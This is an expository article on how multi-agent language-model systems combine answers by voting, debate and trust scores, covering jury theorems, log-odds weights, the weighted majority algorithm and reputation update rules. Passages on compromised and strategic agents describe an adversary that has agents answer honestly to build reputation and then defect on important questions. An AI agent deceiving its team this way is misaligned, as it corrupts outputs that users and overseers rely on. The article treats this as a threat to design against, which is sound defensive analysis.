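# Trust scores for language-model agents that debate and vote

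## How agents debate and vote, and where a trust score enters

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and it can give different answers to the same question. One way to get a more dependable answer is to ask several models, or several copies of one model, and combine their answers. Each model or copy in such a system is called an agent. It has its own instructions and submits its answer under an identity the system can recognise on later questions. Some systems also keep a trust score for each agent, a number that rises and falls with the agent's record and determines how much its answer counts. Papers also call this number credibility or reputation.

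### Propose, debate, decide

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work on a question into three stages. One example that shows all three asks for the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19, so the centre is (3, −1). In the propose stage, ten agents work alone and each submits an initial answer, usually with its reasoning. In the debate stage, each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and may revise its own answer. This stage can last several rounds, and some systems skip it. In the decide stage, a rule turns the final answers into a single output. Suppose seven agents end with (3, −1) and three with (3, 1).

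Under a majority vote every agent counts equally and the most common answer wins, even if it has less than half the votes. If yᵢ is the answer of agent i, the output is

ŷ = the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = a],

where 1[yᵢ = a] equals 1 if agent i gave answer a and 0 otherwise. A weighted vote multiplies each agent's vote by a weight wᵢ:

ŷ = the answer a that maximises Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[yᵢ = a].

With equal weights the two rules agree, and (3, −1) wins by seven to three. If the seven agents each have weight 1 and the other three each have weight w, the wrong answer wins when 3w exceeds 7, which happens when w is above about 2.33. A trust score usually enters the procedure as the source of these weights. It can therefore let a correct minority win, but it can also let three wrong agents with high scores outvote seven correct ones.

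Few debate systems weight their votes. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, found that 46.4% of decision mechanisms were majority voting, 20.6% were consensus (the agents talk until all agree) and 5.2% were weighted voting. The choice of rule affects results. On legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) reports that consensus generally did better than voting with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did significantly better with models of about 8 billion. In its tests, the smaller models tended to adopt whichever line of reasoning came first or dominated.

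### Why majorities tend to be right

The case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If a question has two possible answers and each voter is independently right with the same probability p, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows from one odd number to the next, and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five 68%, a majority of eleven 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. Because the voters' errors are independent, the share of correct votes in a large group is likely to be close to p, and therefore above one half.

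Most questions put to language models have more than two possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes an extension by List and Goodin to such cases, in which the most common answer still becomes reliable in large groups if each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. An agent that picks the right centre only 40% of the time meets this condition if it picks each wrong centre less than 40% of the time.

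The theorem rests on three conditions, and a team of agents can break each of them.

- **Independence.** Keeping the votes secret does not secure it. Voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and methods, and whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest. Language models have a great deal in common in this respect; *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes.
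- **Competence.** If p is below one half on a two-answer question, extra voters make the result worse. Competence also varies with the question. A group that is right on most questions can be reliably wrong on those where the evidence misleads, and adding members does not help there.
- **Sincerity.** Each voter must report what it believes. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, pointed out that most proofs silently assume this, and that sincere voting by everyone need not be rational even when all voters want the correct result. A juror's vote in a jury of nine matters only when the other eight split four to four. A juror who believes in guilt can reason that, in such a split, four competent colleagues believe in innocence, and so vote to acquit against her own belief.

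Agents that simply try to answer correctly probably do not reason like this juror. An agent that aims for a wrong output violates sincerity more seriously, because its vote has the same effect as that of a voter with p close to zero. If nine independent agents are each right 80% of the time on a two-answer question, their majority is right 98% of the time. Replacing two of them with agents that always vote for the wrong answer lowers this to 85%.

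Debate affects two of the conditions. Agents that read one another's reasons become less independent, but they may become more competent because each has more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that discussion usually makes people more competent, though it sometimes spreads errors. Whether debate helps language models on balance has to be tested by experiment.

### What debate adds to the vote

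Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from that of voting. They gave five agents, all running on the same model, questions from seven benchmarks that ranged from arithmetic and school mathematics to medicine, formal logic and common sense. In one condition they took a majority vote on the initial answers. In the others the agents first debated for two, three or five rounds, under three arrangements: every agent read all the others, each agent read only some of the others, or a central agent merged the answers. They ran every condition on two small open models. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent, was as follows:

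| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent (mean of five runs) | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, all read all, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, all read all, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each reads some, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote on initial answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) pools the two models and separates the effect of voting from that of debate. A single agent averages 67.0%, a vote on five answers 74.7%, and two rounds of debate 71.5%. Voting thus adds 7.6 percentage points, and the debate that follows takes away 3.1 of them. Comparing only the first two rows would therefore credit debate with a gain that comes from voting. The comparison also favors debate, because the vote uses only the answers that the agents produced before they began to debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi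 found a similar pattern in an audit of nine published studies, where systems whose agents communicate scored on average 4.2 points below baselines that drew several answers without communication or matched the computing budget.

The averages hide differences between models and benchmarks. With Qwen, the vote leads only because of arithmetic, where it scored 99% against 76% for two rounds of full debate. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%, and debate did better on medicine and common-sense questions. With Llama, the vote still leads when arithmetic is left out. Choi and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model on two of the benchmarks, where the vote matched the best debate or slightly beat it. These results cover only small and mid-sized models, and they support the claim that debate adds little to a vote more strongly than the claim that debate does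 harm.

They explain this with a simple model of how an agent uses its peers' answers. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, draws its own answer at random in proportion to those weights, and after each round adds one unit to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer. For example, an agent with 6 units on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer. Suppose it sees five answers, each correct with probability 0.6. On average three are correct and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the belief is still 0.6. A particular debate may move the belief towards the truth or away from it, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the belief a martingale. In the experiments, the mean accuracy of individual agents also stayed nearly flat from round to round.

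That conclusion follows largely from the model's assumption that a correct answer is no more persuasive to an agent than a wrong one. The assumption does not hold for an agent that can recognise a sound derivation. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the result alongside a rival analysis by Hu and colleagues, which proves that debate can beat the initial majority under other conditions. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports debates whose round-by-round behaviour departs from neutrality.

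Some experiments favour debate, though often by thin margins. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer product attributes such as shape from a picture and a short text. Two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote over ten separate runs, which uses the same number of model calls. A second table in the paper gives 86.8% for the same debate set-up, which would reduce the lead to about two products in 1,610. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared plain debate with majority voting on four small models. Debate averaged higher on two of them and lower on the other two.

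A trust-weighted system should therefore be tested against an unweighted majority vote over the same agents. Beating a single agent shows little, because a majority vote on the initial answers does that too and needs no record-keeping. Choi and colleagues' results give some idea of how far a system could improve on the vote. When they froze every agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires knowing the correct answers in advance, five rounds of full debate with Qwen reached 82.9%, six points above the vote. Two practical variants that steered agents towards the previous round's majority reached only about 76%, just under the vote. A trust score could supply some of the missing information about which answers are correct, if agents with high scores are more likely to be right on the question at hand.

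### Record, confidence and inspection

A system can weight each answer by the agent's record, by the agent's confidence in that answer, or by the results of inspecting the answer. Only weighting by record requires a trust score.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) bases each agent's score on its past performance. A judge model outside the team grades the team's answer, and the system divides the resulting reward or penalty among the agents in proportion to their contributions. The system then gives the accumulated scores to a coordinating model to use when it writes later answers, instead of multiplying votes by them.

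An agent's confidence can be computed without a record of its past answers. Nguyen and colleagues compute it from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its own answer. They warn that such figures are often badly calibrated, so answers given with 90% confidence may be right far less than 90% of the time. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that if confidence does track correctness, using it in the belief updates removes the neutrality in Choi and colleagues' model and makes belief in the truth rise on average.

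Inspection means examining an answer and its reasoning without considering which agent submitted them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning because a shared bias can lead many agents to the same wrong answer, and counting votes cannot detect this.

Record, confidence and inspection can each favor a different answer to the circle question. Suppose the agent with the best record gets one sign wrong and submits (3, 1). A second agent, with a middling record and the highest confidence, halves the coefficients −6 and 2 but forgets to reverse the signs, and submits (−3, 1). A third, with a poor record and low confidence, submits (3, −1). A majority vote is tied. Weighting by record selects (3, 1), and weighting by confidence selects (−3, 1). An inspector that multiplies out the squares finds that only (3,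 −1) gives back −6x and +2y. Inspection works well here because anyone can check the answer in a line of algebra. On a disputed diagnosis or a summary of a long document, the inspector may be no more reliable than the agents, and a long record can then be the better guide.

### Weak, compromised and strategic agents

How far an agent's record can be trusted depends on why it gives wrong answers. A weak agent gives them because it lacks ability. It may drop signs in one circle problem out of three and will keep doing so at about that rate, so its past errors predict future ones and it should get a lower weight.

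A compromised agent was reliable until someone altered its instructions, its memory or the material it reads. Its earlier record no longer reflects how it behaves, so its trust score stays too high until enough new errors accumulate.

A strategic adversary takes the scoring rule into account when choosing its errors. Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary of this kind that controls a limited number of agents, decides on each question which of them will attack, and may have them answer honestly for as long as it takes to build the reputation it uses in the attack. The answer (3, 1) looks the same from all three kinds of agent, and no one can tell them apart from a single question.

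A trust score has several requirements that a majority vote does not. The agents need lasting identities, because a record is useless if the system cannot match an agent to its past answers or if an agent with a bad score can return under a new name. They must also answer enough questions for the score to be reliable. After 20 questions, the observed accuracy of an agent that is right 80% of the time still has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Those questions must resemble the ones to come, since a good record in algebra may mean little for medicine. Finally, the system needs feedback after each question. An answer key is the best kind, but a system that had the key for every question would not need the agents. In ordinary use, it has to rely on occasional checks, a judge's grades or agreement among the agents. A score built from grades or agreement measures closeness to the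 judge or the group, which is a good guide to correctness only where they are usually right.

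## How much weight a good record justifies

Even if the feedback is perfect and the system knows how often each agent is right, it still has to turn those figures into weights. An agent that is right 90% of the time should get more weight than one that is right 60% of the time, but the percentages alone don't determine whether its vote should count one and a half times as much or five times as much. There is an exact answer if the agents err independently and their accuracy stays constant. If their accuracy can change, perhaps deliberately, a different rule still limits the total number of mistakes, but its guarantee is weaker.

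### The best weights when accuracy is known

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely before anyone votes. Agent i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct. Some agents vote for A and the rest vote for B. If A is correct, the probability of exactly this pattern of votes is the product of pᵢ over the agents that voted for A, times the product of 1 − pⱼ over the agents that voted for B. If B is correct, the two factors swap roles. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

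P(votes | A is correct) / P(votes | B is correct) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) ÷ ∏ⱼ pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ),

where i runs over the agents that voted for A and j over those that voted for B. A is the more probable answer exactly when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the system should choose A when the A voters' total of ln(p/(1 − p)) is larger than the B voters' total. This is a weighted vote with

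wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

If an agent is right with probability p, the odds that it is right are p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of those odds is called the log-odds. No other rule is right more often than weighting each agent's vote by its log-odds, because this rule picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) established this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984) presented it with examples in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. If one answer is more likely before the vote, the other needs a larger weighted majority to win, but the agents' weights stay the same.

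An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so a system can compute it without knowing who else is on the team. The agent's influence on the result also depends on the other agents' weights. Shapley and Grofman consider three voters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The log-odds of the first two add up to less than the third's, so the third decides every question and the group is right 70% of the time, compared with 67% under a majority vote. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 0.65, any two voters outweigh the remaining one, so the best rule is a simple majority vote, which is right 72% of the time.

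An agent with p = 0.5 gets a weight of zero, since its vote is no better than a coin toss. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. If the system reverses the votes of an agent that is right only 20% of the time on two-answer questions, that agent is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) cautions that such weights, though mathematically optimal, can cause problems in practice. An agent with a measured accuracy of 45% may actually be slightly better than chance, and reversing its vote would then discard good information. An adversary that expects the system to reverse its vote can also do damage by answering correctly. Replacing negative weights with zero avoids both problems and loses only what the system could have learned from reliably wrong agents.

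*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with K possible answers, the best weight becomes ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). An agent's errors are divided evenly among K − 1 wrong answers, so it picks each wrong answer with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). Agreement between two independent agents is therefore stronger evidence than it is on a two-answer question. The weight is zero at p = 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. An agent that is right 40% of the time has a negative weight on a two-answer question and a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69, on a four-answer question.

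The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly and that agents err independently. Ai and colleagues shuffle the order of the options to meet the first assumption, so that no label is a more likely mistake than another. Shuffling cannot stop two agents from choosing the same plausible wrong answer, which can then receive far more weight than it should.

### One good agent among five

Five agents answer a two-answer question. One is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. Under a majority vote, the group is right in two kinds of case. If the best agent is right, at least two of the other four must also be right, which has a probability of 0.8208. If the best agent is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which has a probability of 0.4752. The majority is therefore right with probability

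0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752 = 0.786.

Weighting each agent's vote by its accuracy doesn't stop the group from doing worse than its best member. The best agent gets a weight of 0.9 and the other four get 0.6 each. If one other agent votes with the best agent, they lose 1.5 to 1.8. If two do, they win 2.1 to 1.2. An unweighted vote has the same outcomes, so the group's accuracy is still 78.6%, compared with 90% for the best agent alone.

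Log-odds weighting gives the best agent a weight of ln 9 = 2.20 and each of the other four a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41. The four have a combined weight of only 1.62, so the best agent decides every vote, even when all the others oppose it, and the group is right 90% of the time.

The outcome depends on how many ordinary votes the best agent's vote is worth. It must be worth more than two to win with one supporter against three opponents, and more than four to win alone against all four. If it is worth two or less, the majority decides. If it is worth between two and four, the best agent loses only when the other four all disagree with it, and the group is right 89.0% of the time. The table shows how much an agent's vote is worth under three formulas, counting the vote of an agent with p = 0.6 as one.

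| Accuracy p | Weight p | Weight p − ½ | Weight ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.65 | 4.9 | 11.3 |

Weights equal to an agent's accuracy p vary little, so even a nearly perfect agent counts for less than two mediocre ones. Log-odds weights rise faster with accuracy and grow without limit as p approaches 1. The weight p − ½ is nearly proportional to log-odds for agents of modest accuracy, but it can't exceed ½ even for excellent ones. In the example, it makes the best agent count for exactly as much as the other four combined, so the vote is tied when all four oppose it. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the group is right 89.5% of the time, almost as often as with log-odds weights.

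Different weights often produce the same decisions, because the outcome depends only on which groups of agents have enough combined weight to win. In *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts*, Karotkin, Nitzan and Paroush work with just seven weighted majority rules that can be optimal for panels of up to five. A small team therefore needs only roughly correct weights. In the example, log-odds weights let the best agent decide alone whenever its accuracy is above 83.5%, so any estimate between 84% and 99% leads to the same decisions.

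Steep weights do not always let one agent outvote all the others. In Shapley and Grofman's example, five voters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, and either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time. With log-odds weights, the best two decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they do not, which raises the accuracy to 92.7%. Weak agents also have more influence when a question has more possible answers. If the first team of five faces a question with four options and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the best agent's vote is worth 2.2 of the others' votes rather than 5.4, so three others that agree can outvote it unless the fourth sides with it. Log-odds weights are then right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best agent alone and 88.2% for the most common answer.

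A majority vote also comes closer to an optimally weighted vote as the number of options grows. Ai and colleagues simulated four agents with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Optimal weights beat the majority vote by 6.2 percentage points with two options (91.4% against 85.1%) and by 1.3 points with ten. Much of the advantage of weighting therefore depends on how likely wrong agents are to choose the same answer.

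Their tests on real language models showed smaller gains. They combined four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama3.1-8B and Phi-4) on three tasks: choosing the better of two responses, answering four-option exam questions, and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers. They estimated each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them, without an answer key, and put the estimates into the log-odds formula.

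| Task | Majority vote | Log-odds weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two responses | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Dropping out of the programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The four models had similar accuracy on each task, so there was little for weights to correct. With other combinations of strong and weak models, the gains reached 14 points, and the weighted vote beat the majority in 47 of 48 pairings of team and task. On the exam, the weighted vote did worse than the best model. In theory, this should not be expected if the models err independently and the system knows their accuracies, so at least one of those assumptions probably failed.

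### Short records and mixed skills

In practice the system has to estimate each agent's accuracy from its record. If an agent was right on k of m questions, the natural estimate is k/m. But with this estimate, the log-odds formula gives infinite weight to any agent with a perfect record, which is more likely when m is small. After five questions, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the four weaker agents in the example has a perfect record, and a 41% chance that the best agent has made a mistake. Both happen about one time in nine, and the system then gives complete control to an agent that is right 60% of the time.

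Steep weights also magnify smaller errors. For an agent with p = 0.9, the log-odds estimate after 20 questions has a standard error of about 0.75 around the true weight of 2.20. For an agent with p = 0.6, the standard error is about 0.46 and the true weight is only 0.41, so 20 questions are too few to tell whether the agent deserves any weight.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013) analyse two remedies in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. One is to use the flatter weight k/m − ½, which stays between −½ and ½ however short the record is, but gives an outstanding agent less influence than it should have. They conjecture that, when the agents' accuracies are known, using this weight lowers the vote's accuracy by at most 6.25 percentage points.

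The other remedy starts from an assumption about how accuracies vary among agents, in the form of a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability. It has two parameters, α and β, which act like imaginary right and wrong answers added to the agent's record. The best weight is then

w = ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

With α = β = 1, a new agent starts with a weight of zero. Five right answers out of five give it a weight of ln 6, or 1.79, and 45 out of 50 give 2.04. The longer record now gets more weight despite its five mistakes. As records grow, the imaginary answers matter less and the weight approaches the true log-odds.

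Berend and Kontorovich compared these weights in simulations with five experts. They first chose the experts' accuracies to put the flatter weights at the greatest disadvantage, and the direct log-odds estimate still needed about 13 questions per expert to overtake the flatter weights. When they instead drew each expert's accuracy at random between 0 and 1, it needed about 60. The weights with imaginary answers beat both alternatives throughout this second simulation, where the assumed distribution of accuracies exactly matched the true one. A real system would have to guess that distribution. If its agents are usually right about 70% of the time, starting each one with seven imaginary right answers and three wrong ones is more sensible than assuming 50% accuracy.

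A long record can mislead too if it mixes different kinds of question. Suppose one agent is right on 95% of algebra questions and 55% of medical questions, and another is right on 75% of both. On an equal mix of the two subjects, each agent is right 75% of the time, so they get the same weight. If a coin toss settles their disagreements, the pair is also right 75% of the time. A system that keeps a separate score for each subject would follow the first agent on algebra and the second on medicine, and would be right 85% of the time.

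However, separate scores need more data. Sixty questions spread over six subjects leave ten per subject, fewer than the direct log-odds estimate needed in either simulation. A system can compromise by using the agent's overall record to set α and β for each subject, so that a subject score moves away from the overall score only as evidence accumulates. Ai and colleagues leave setting weights for individual questions to future work.

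Differences in difficulty do less harm. Ai and colleagues also analyse a model in which an agent's log-odds of answering a two-answer question correctly equal its ability multiplied by the question's easiness. Halving the easiness halves every agent's log-odds, so the same side still has the larger total. The best weight is therefore the agent's ability, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. Agents need separate weights for different kinds of question when the kind of question changes which agents are better, as it does with algebra and medicine.

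### When accuracy can change

The log-odds rule treats past accuracy as a fixed property of the agent. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) drops this assumption and makes none about how questions, correct answers or errors arise. Its goal is only to keep the system from making many more mistakes than its best agent.

1. Give every agent a weight of 1.
2. For each question, output the winner of the weighted vote.
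3. Obtain the correct answer.
4. Multiply the weight of every agent that was wrong by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1. Leave the other weights as they are, and go on to the next question.

(This β is a penalty, not the parameter of the Beta distribution.) Suppose β = ½ and the same three of five agents are wrong on two questions in a row. They win the first vote by 3 to 2. Each of their weights then drops to ½, so they lose the second vote by 1.5 to 2.

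Setting β to zero would expel each agent at its first mistake. If one of the n agents never makes a mistake, the system makes at most log₂ n mistakes under this rule, because each one removes at least half of the remaining agents. But as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, the rule fails once every agent has made a mistake, which usually happens quite soon. A β above zero lets agents keep some influence after a mistake.

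We can prove the guarantee for β = ½ by tracking the total weight W of all agents, which starts at n. Let M be the number of mistakes the system makes and m the number its best agent makes.

When the system is wrong, the agents that were wrong held at least half of W. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total, so W falls to at most ¾ of its previous value. When the system is right, W stays the same or falls. After M mistakes, therefore,

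W ≤ n · (¾)^M.

The best agent's weight has been halved m times and equals (½)^m. The total cannot be smaller than the weight of one of its members, so

(½)^m ≤ n · (¾)^M.

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ n).

With ten agents, the best of which makes 20 mistakes, the bound is 2.41 × (20 + 3.32), or about 56 mistakes. Doubling the number of agents adds only about 2.4 mistakes to the bound. Littlestone and Warmuth state the result for questions with two possible answers, but the proof also works for questions with more, because when the output is wrong, the correct answer has no more weight than the output. The correct answer therefore has at most half of the total weight, and the agents that are wrong hold the rest.

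A milder penalty improves the bound over long records. As β approaches 1, the factor in front of m falls from 2.41 towards 2, but the part of the bound that depends on the number of agents grows. No deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2. If one agent always answers A, another always answers B, and an opponent makes the correct answer the opposite of whatever the system outputs, the system is wrong every time, while the better agent is wrong at most half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth also analyse a version that follows one agent picked at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Its long-run expected error rate can come arbitrarily close to that of the best agent.

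### What the bound covers

The proof doesn't assume that the agents are independent or honest. If one of the ten agents makes 20 mistakes, the system makes at most 56, even if the other nine are adversaries that coordinate their answers and know every weight. The log-odds rule has no such guarantee, because its accuracy depends on agents continuing to behave as they did before.

The usefulness of the 56-mistake bound depends on the number of questions. Over 1,000 questions, it is an error rate of 5.6%, compared with 2% for the best agent. Over 100 questions, it is 56%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the long run, the bound with halving beats a coin toss only if the best agent is wrong on fewer than about 21% of questions. For the team with one agent at 90% and four at 60%, it guarantees an accuracy of about 76%, but the algorithm would usually do much better if the agents are stable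 and independent. The best agent's vote counts eight times as much as another agent's once it has made three fewer mistakes, which takes about ten questions on average.

Under these stable conditions, the algorithm tends to follow the best agent and may miss a more accurate combination of agents. Its penalties keep accumulating, so its weights become more unequal as the record grows, while log-odds weights settle at fixed values. With Shapley and Grofman's five voters, whichever of the two best voters has made fewer mistakes would soon decide nearly every question alone. The group would then be right about 90% of the time, compared with 92.7% under log-odds weights.

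The bound also limits only the total number of mistakes, with every question counted equally, so the 56 mistakes can all fall on the questions that matter most. An agent that answers honestly on easy questions and defects on an important one can stay within the bound.

Old mistakes can also hold back an agent that has since become the best. After twenty halvings, it has about a millionth of its original weight, and it regains influence only as the current leaders make mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore propose a variant that stops cutting an agent's weight once its share of the total is very small. With ten agents, halving and a minimum share of about 0.1%, the system makes at most about 27 + 2.47m mistakes in each period, where m is the number made by the best agent of that period. The system needs no information about when one period ends and the next begins. Over a single period,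 the original algorithm makes at most about 8 + 2.41m mistakes, so the variant's limit is about 19 mistakes higher even if the best agent never changes.

Finally, the guarantee requires correct feedback. If the feedback is wrong on r questions, the best agent may appear to make as many as m + r mistakes, and the system may make up to r further mistakes that the feedback does not reveal. The bound becomes 2.41(m + r + log₂ n) + r. With ten agents, m = 20 and r = 10, the bound rises from 56 to 90, so each error in the feedback can add about 3.4 mistakes. Questions without feedback leave the weights unchanged, and the bound does not cover them.

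Recent language-model systems use the algorithm with feedback of varying quality. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) applies it to several models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes the same algorithm for agents that choose among software tools. The method in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) also learns voting weights as questions arrive, and the optimal weights for questions with two possible answers are log-odds.

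The SQL system compares a model's query with a known correct one when it can, and otherwise checks only whether the query ran. A query can run without error and still return the wrong rows, so in the second case the bound limits only the number of queries that fail to run, and a model that writes valid but wrong queries keeps its full weight.

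## Scores learned from past accuracy

If a system can check each agent's answer separately, it needs only a rule for turning the results into a trust score. The usual rules are simple and differ mainly in how long an old answer affects the score. Learning from accuracy is harder when the system gets feedback only on the team's joint answer, because it must then work out which agents were responsible for the result.

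### Three update rules

The Beta reputation score, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, counts an agent's right and wrong answers. If the agent was right on k of m questions, its score is

s = (k + 1)/(m + 2).

The Beta score adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to an agent's record, so a new agent starts at ½ and its score approaches its observed accuracy as the record grows. The added answers also make the log-odds of the score equal to Berend and Kontorovich's weight with α = β = 1. Zhang and colleagues, who use the Beta score as a baseline, weight each agent in proportion to the score rather than its log-odds, which gives outstanding agents too little influence.

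An exponential moving average keeps no counts. After each question it moves the score a fixed fraction λ of the way towards the latest result:

new s = (1 − λ) · old s + λx,

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.15 and start every agent at 0.5. The table follows both rules through eight answers, six of them right.

| Answer | Result | Beta score | Moving average |
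|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | right | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 2 | right | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 5 | right | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 6 | right | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 8 | right | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The two scores end close together, but they respond differently to new answers. After m answers, the next one moves the Beta score by (x − s)/(m + 3). The first answer moves it by 0.17, and after a hundred answers no single result can move it by more than about 0.01. The moving average moves 15% of the way to the latest result, however long the record is.

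The order of the answers affects only the moving average. It would have ended at 0.76 if the two mistakes had come first and at 0.59 if they had come last, while the Beta score is 0.70 either way. The moving average can therefore track changes in an agent's accuracy, but it stays noisy when accuracy is constant. With λ = 0.15, it is about as precise in the long run as a plain average over twelve answers. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, its standard error settles at about 11 percentage points, while the Beta score's standard error falls to about 4 points after a hundred questions.

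A system can combine the two rules by multiplying the Beta counts, including the imaginary answers, by a factor such as 0.85 before adding each new result. The score behaves like the Beta score at first, then like the moving average as the total count approaches its limit of 1/0.15, or about 6.7 answers. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reputation score of this general type, which updates a prior estimate with new evidence and discounts old behaviour. Its experiments measure how well the wider system detects attacks and how fast it runs, so they provide no separate evidence about the score.

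TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006 for rating players of online games, learns from rankings. It represents an agent's skill by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where σ expresses how uncertain the estimate still is. Suppose agent W does better than agent L on a question. Leaving ties aside, the update is

c² = 2b² + σ_W² + σ_L² and t = (μ_W − μ_L)/c,

new μ_W = μ_W + (σ_W²/c) · v(t),

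new μ_L = μ_L − (σ_L²/c) · v(t),

and each agent's σ² shrinks by the factor 1 − (σ²/c²) · v(t) · (v(t) + t).

The constant b describes how much an agent's performance varies from question to question. The function v(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. It is small when the favourite wins and large when the favourite loses, so a surprise moves both estimates much further than an expected result does. For example, v(−1) is about five times v(1). More uncertain estimates also move further, because σ² multiplies the change.

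Zhang and colleagues start every agent at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, with b = 25/6. When two new agents meet, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall from 8.3 to 7.2. They base each agent's weight on the score μ − 3σ, which is high only if the agent's skill is high and well established. This score starts at 0 and becomes 7.6 for the winner and −0.8 for the loser. The weight grows exponentially with the score, by a factor of 2.7 for every 4.2 points. In a team of two, the winner's vote is then worth about 7.5 times the loser's after one question, which is far more than one answer can justify.

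Ranking agents against each other accounts for the difficulty of a question. If every agent fails a hard question, their Beta scores all fall, while TrueSkill records a tie. But a question that every agent gets right, or every agent gets wrong, reveals little about which agent is better. With graded feedback, ranking can also count trivial differences as wins. Zhang and colleagues treat two agents as tied only if their grades are practically identical, so one correct agent can beat another by a thousandth of a point.

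The grades in the experiments are estimates of quality made without the answer key. The Beta rule uses each grade to split an answer between right and wrong, so an answer graded 0.7 adds 0.7 to the agent's count of right answers and 0.3 to its count of wrong ones.

### When only the team is graded

All three rules need a separate result for each agent, but often a system gets only one result for the whole team. For example, a user accepts or rejects the joint answer, or a program that several agents wrote together passes or fails its tests. The credit problem is deciding how much each agent contributed to that result.

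On questions with short answers, the system can use the team's result to score some or all of the agents. Suppose the question asks for the centre of a circle. If the team's answer is (3, −1) and it is correct, every agent that submitted (3, −1) was right and every other agent was wrong. If the team's answer is (3, 1) and it is wrong, the agents that submitted (3, 1) were wrong, but the system can't score the agents that disagreed because the result doesn't show whether (3, −1) or (−3, 1) was correct.

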